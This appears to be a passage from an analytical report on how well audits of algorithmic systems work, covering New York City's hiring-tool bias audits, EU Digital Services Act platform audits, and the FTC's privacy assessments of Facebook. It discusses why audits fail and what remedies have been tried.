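In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) analysed all 116 audits they could find up to November 2024, from 44 reports. In 53% of the audits, they found at least one impact ratio below 0.8, a sign of possible discrimination. These low ratios were always for an ethnic group or a combination of ethnicity and sex.

This conflicts less than it seems to with the earlier finding of nine low ratios in 386. One audit can report ratios for up to 23 groups. If each ratio independently had a 2.3% chance of being below 0.8, the share of audits with at least one low ratio would be:

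1 − 0.977^23 ≈ 41%

The ratios are often unreliable. In 83% of the audits, the auditor did not know the sex or ethnicity of some applicants and left them out of the calculation. Suppose another 50 people had applied to the lender without stating their sex. If all 50 were women and the tool rejected every one, the women's selection rate would be 54 out of 250, or 21.6%, and their impact ratio would fall from 0.9 to 0.72. Gerchick and colleagues applied this worst-case assumption to the ratios they could check and found that 70% might be below 0.8. When they assumed instead that the missing applicants resembled the others, the figure was 28%.

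Some audits did not measure the employer's own hiring. The law lets auditors pool data from several employers that use the same tool, so an employer can post an audit that contains little or none of its own data. The law also allows "test data" when there is too little real data. In some cases the auditor used a random number generator to produce applicants' scores, which tend to look fair however biased the tool is.

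### One problem or seventeen

New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law. In December 2025 the state comptroller, an elected official who audits public bodies, published a review of the department's first two years of enforcement. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the department had reviewed 32 companies' posted audits and identified one case of non-compliance. The comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential cases in the same audits.

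The comptroller's staff also called the city's helpline with questions about hiring tools, and 75% of their calls never reached the department. The department relied on complaints to find offenders, and this fault could explain much of the lack of complaints under the law. An official who looked only at the number of complaints might have concluded that employers were complying.

This was an outside audit of a regulator, and it worked fairly well. The comptroller did not depend on the department for fees, checked the original documents and ran its own tests. The department agreed to most of the recommendations, including better complaint handling and, where appropriate, interviews and demonstrations of the hiring tools. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department has since gained a new commissioner, more money and staff, and a research division, and that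 algorithmic decisions are among its priorities. The added capacity makes enforcement more likely, but employers will probably wait to see a penalty before taking the law more seriously.

### Europe's platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) applies to websites and apps that carry other people's content. Platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU have extra duties, such as assessing and reducing "systemic risks" to public health, elections and fundamental rights. Many of these duties concern AI, because platforms use it to recommend posts and remove illegal ones. Zornetta (2026) notes in *Beyond Self-Reporting* that critics had long doubted the data platforms published about themselves and called for someone to verify it.

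Article 37 requires each of these companies to pay for a yearly independent audit. Google (2025) explains that the auditor gives a separate opinion on every audited duty, which can be positive, positive with comments, or negative. If the opinion is either of the last two, the auditor recommends changes. The company publishes the audit report and its own report on what it did about the recommendations.

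| | First round, late 2024 | Second round, late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Platforms with a negative overall result | 18 of 19 | 19 of 21 |
| Positive opinions on single duties | 72% | 79% |
| Positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Negative | 11% | 6% |

The first-round overall results come from Compact's *From regulation to reality*. The other figures come from Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act*, which draws on an analysis by KPMG, a DSA auditor. Nearly every platform failed overall because one failed duty is enough for an overall fail. A platform with 80 audited duties and an average second-round record would have failed about five and passed the rest. Duties on content moderation drew the most negative opinions that year, according to KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports*.

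These results differ sharply from New York's, where hardly any unfavourable ratios were public in the first months. In Europe, the European Commission, rather than the companies, decides which platforms the duty covers, and companies must publish bad reports as well as good ones.

Compact reads the fall in negative opinions, from 11% to 6%, as a measurable improvement in compliance. Some of the fall probably does reflect better compliance, because companies had a year to fix the faults their auditors had described. But four platforms were new to the second round. The three percentages also add to 100, which suggests that they leave out duties on which the auditor gave no opinion. A platform could therefore improve the average by replacing a negative opinion with no opinion, and at least one did.

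### The auditor that X replaced

In the first round, auditors declined to give an opinion on many duties that the Commission was already investigating. For Facebook, EY reached no conclusion on 14 provisions of the act. The auditors argued that the Commission might hold evidence they had not seen. Holznagel (2025), in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, replies that Article 37 contains no exemption for duties under investigation, and that EY itself reported Facebook's full cooperation. Holznagel's argument is stronger, because an auditor can give an opinion on the evidence it has and note the investigation. Readers also most need a second view on the duties under investigation.

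FTI Consulting, which audited the social network X, found that X had failed to assess properly how its recommendations, moderation, advertising and use of data contributed to systemic risks. Albert (2025), in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, reports that X declined to follow FTI's recommendations on these assessments, saying that the European Commission might interpret the law differently. X then hired another firm, BDO, which gave no conclusion on any matter the Commission was investigating.

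Companies may change auditors for good reasons, and some EU rules on financial audits require them to, so the switch doesn't prove that X wanted a softer report. But it does show that a critical audit can be followed by a change of auditor without any change in the criticised conduct. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million over advertising transparency and its misleading verification badges, but it relied on its own investigation.

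Researchers also criticise the favourable opinions. Under its agreement with Facebook's owner, Meta, EY would not give opinions on how to interpret the law. For many duties, the criteria in its report are the text of the act plus management's own definitions. The act requires platforms to suspend users who "frequently" post clearly illegal content, and Facebook defined this as seven violations in a year, after which it blocks the user for 24 hours. Holznagel found no case in which EY questioned such a definition. Auditors also did little testing of their own, such as submitting a large number of complaints and timing the replies. When DSA Observatory's *DSA Audits* compared eight platforms' rules for influencers, it found that reports on the same duty varied considerably in how they documented compliance.

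The audits did make such definitions public. Before the first round, outsiders could not see that the limit was seven violations. Regulators and campaigners can now dispute that number. The third round, which covers 2025–26, was due to give auditors more guidance to draw on, including a code of conduct on disinformation and the Commission's guidelines on protecting children.

### Facebook's favourable assessments

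In 2012 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) settled charges that Facebook had deceived users about their privacy. Its order required Facebook to run a privacy programme and have an independent professional assess it every two years for 20 years. Facebook hired the accounting firm PwC, which concluded that the company's privacy controls were working well enough to give reasonable assurance, including for the two-year periods ending in February 2015 and February 2017.

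During the first of those periods, a researcher used a personality quiz on Facebook to collect data and passed it to Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy. About 270,000 people installed the quiz. Facebook's rules at the time also let an app collect data about users' friends, so the researcher may have obtained data on as many as 87 million people. Facebook learned of the transfer in December 2015, during the second period, but the public didn't learn its scale until March 2018.

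The assessments could be favourable because the order had PwC judge Facebook against a privacy programme that Facebook had designed and described. That programme allowed apps to collect friends' data, so the collection would not have appeared as a failed control. Passing the data on was forbidden, but this happened outside Facebook's systems. Facebook relied largely on developers' promises not to do it, and an examiner could confirm that those promises existed without learning whether anyone had broken them. The public versions of the reports are heavily redacted, so outsiders can't tell how far PwC tested the controls over developers, or whether a more sceptical examiner working under the same order would have caught the problem.

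In 2019 the FTC announced a $5 billion penalty against Facebook and a new order that tightened the rules for outside assessments. The assessor must gather and test evidence independently and may not rely primarily on management's assertions. The FTC can approve and remove the assessor. If the data of 500 or more users is compromised, Facebook must report it to both the FTC and the assessor within 30 days of finding out.

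In 2023 the FTC said that the assessor under the new order had found several gaps and weaknesses in Meta's privacy programme, and it accused the company of breaking the order. Meta rejected the accusations. The assessor's criticism came after the rules on evidence changed, which fits the Gujarat result that examiners report more when the rules allow it. But one company's case can't show that the new rules caused the criticism, and the programme may have had different faults by then.

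### Missing evidence and evidence of failure

These cases differ in what they prove, though critics sometimes treat them all as proof that audits don't work. The comptroller's recount is direct evidence of failure, because two teams read the same documents and one missed most of what the other found. The Facebook assessments are evidence that an assessment can be favourable even when there is serious misuse. When an employer has posted no audit, or a DSA report contains no opinion on a duty, the evidence is missing, and the company may or may not be compliant.

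An employer that has posted no audit may still have changed its conduct. If an auditor privately tells an employer that its hiring tool is biased and the employer drops the tool, the employer posts nothing and a researcher counts the audit as missing. In the New York study, one employer said it used automated tools elsewhere but avoided them for jobs in the city to comply with the law. That is a change in conduct, but it doesn't show whether candidates in New York were treated more fairly, since human recruiters can also be biased and the law doesn't require anyone to audit them.

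Nobody can say whether Local Law 144 has reduced discrimination. Finding out would require comparing who gets hired, before and after the law, at employers that post audits and at similar employers that don't. The published audits don't cover the years before the law.

### When a finding goes out of date

An accurate audit can become misleading within two months if the systems it covered change. The lender's 40 systems went through 240 changes in a year, or about one per system every two months. The version of a system that an auditor tests will therefore be in use, on average, for about two of the next twelve months.

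Most changes are too small to affect an audit's conclusion, so a good report would name the ones that do. For example, the auditor of the lender's loan-scoring model could state that the conclusion lapses if the lender retrains the model, uses it for a new type of loan, or lets it refuse applicants without human review. Brundage and colleagues propose such conditions for frontier developers. They want findings to lapse automatically when an important assumption no longer holds, a serious incident to trigger a fresh review, and whatever changes fastest to be monitored continuously.

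New York has tried only the simplest version, in which an audit expires after a year whether or not the tool has changed. Even this was hard to enforce. Gerchick and colleagues found 2024 follow-ups to 13 of the 25 reports from 2023. Many employers or auditors replaced the old audit with the new one at the same web address, and without a version number it was difficult to tell whether both audits covered the same tool. The 30-day rule in Facebook's second order is closer to a review triggered by events, but it depends on the company noticing the incident.

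Conditions for expiry can also be too strict. If every software update cancelled the conclusion, the lender would never have a valid report, and its directors would soon stop checking the date.

### What readers think an audit means

Accountants use the term "expectation gap" for the difference between what the public believes an audit proves and what the auditor examined. When Local Law 144 took effect, a news outlet described it as requiring companies to prove that their hiring software "isn't sexist or racist". The audit covers selection rates by sex and ethnicity, but not age, disability or what happens once a person takes over from the tool.

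Auditors usually state the limits of their work somewhere. EY, for example, wrote in its report on YouTube that it gave no assurance on the design, operation or monitoring of the platform's algorithms. A reader who saw only a positive opinion on systemic risk could reasonably have assumed that EY had examined the recommendation system in depth. The disclaimer protects the auditor, but it would help readers more if it appeared next to the opinion it limits.

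Some companies use audits as publicity. One supplier of hiring software wrote that its bias audit had ensured its screening features were "not influenced by any biases", though the public version of the audit apparently didn't give the number of applicants in each group. One auditor said tools had "passed" even when it lacked demographic data for most applicants, and Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool. All its clients may have had good tools, or those with bad ones may have kept the results private.

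A certificate is also worth little if the evidence behind it is false. In March 2026 an anonymous writer accused Delve, an American start-up that sells compliance software, of supplying customers with fabricated evidence for security and privacy audits. Delve denied this, saying that it offers templates for documenting a company's processes, as its competitors do, and that independent, licensed auditors issue the final reports. The anonymous accusation does not establish that any particular report was false, and a Delve customer may have had good controls.

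The dispute gives buyers a reason to check whether an auditor looked beyond the stored records. If the same software suggests a record's wording, stores it and passes it to the auditor, an auditor who reads only that record can't tell whether the event took place or someone just completed a template. If the lender's supplier has a record of a quarterly security meeting, for example, the auditor could ask for the calendar invitation, or ask two people who attended what they decided.

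### Which remedies anyone has tried

| Limit | Best reply | Has anyone tried it? |
|---|---|---|
| The company chooses the scope | The law sets the scope, and the report lists whatever the auditor left out | Yes, for EU platforms, but auditors still gave no opinion on some important duties |
| The criteria are too loose to fail | An outsider sets the limits | In part: the EU's guidelines on children give auditors a benchmark, but it isn't binding |
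| The evidence comes from management | The auditor gathers its own, sometimes without warning | Yes, under Facebook's second order and in the comptroller's test calls |
| The finding goes out of date | The report states when it expires, and major events trigger a new review | Yearly expiry in New York and incident reports at Facebook; expiry whenever an important assumption fails is mostly still a proposal |
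| Readers take a narrow conclusion for a broad one | The scope and exclusions appear beside the conclusion | EU reports publish them, but often far from the opinion |
| Companies publicise only good results | Every result goes into one public register | The EU requires publication; New York leaves each employer to post its own |

Tighter criteria can make an audit too narrow. For *Going pro?*, Groves, Winecoff and Bogen (2025) interviewed 15 specialists in AI assurance and standards. Many wanted standards to make the work more consistent, but some felt that standards in practice narrow what an assessor looks at. New York and the EU are at opposite extremes. Anyone can recalculate New York's impact ratio, but it leaves out most of what could be wrong with a hiring tool. The EU's duty to reduce systemic risk leaves out very little, and auditors mostly responded by checking whether the paperwork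 was in order. The lender's auditor would do best to combine a few measurable limits with a written judgement on anything those limits don't cover.

Unannounced testing deserves wider use because it is cheap and doesn't depend on the company's records. The comptroller's staff needed only a telephone to discover that most complaints were not reaching the right place. The lender's auditor could test the lender's complaints line the same way.

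This method can't show why a committee approved a model or what a developer knew about its risks. An auditor needs records to answer those questions, but can still request them without warning. An evaluator working inside a frontier developer could pick a past week at random and give the company until that afternoon to produce the records of every release decision made that week, which would leave very little time to tidy them.
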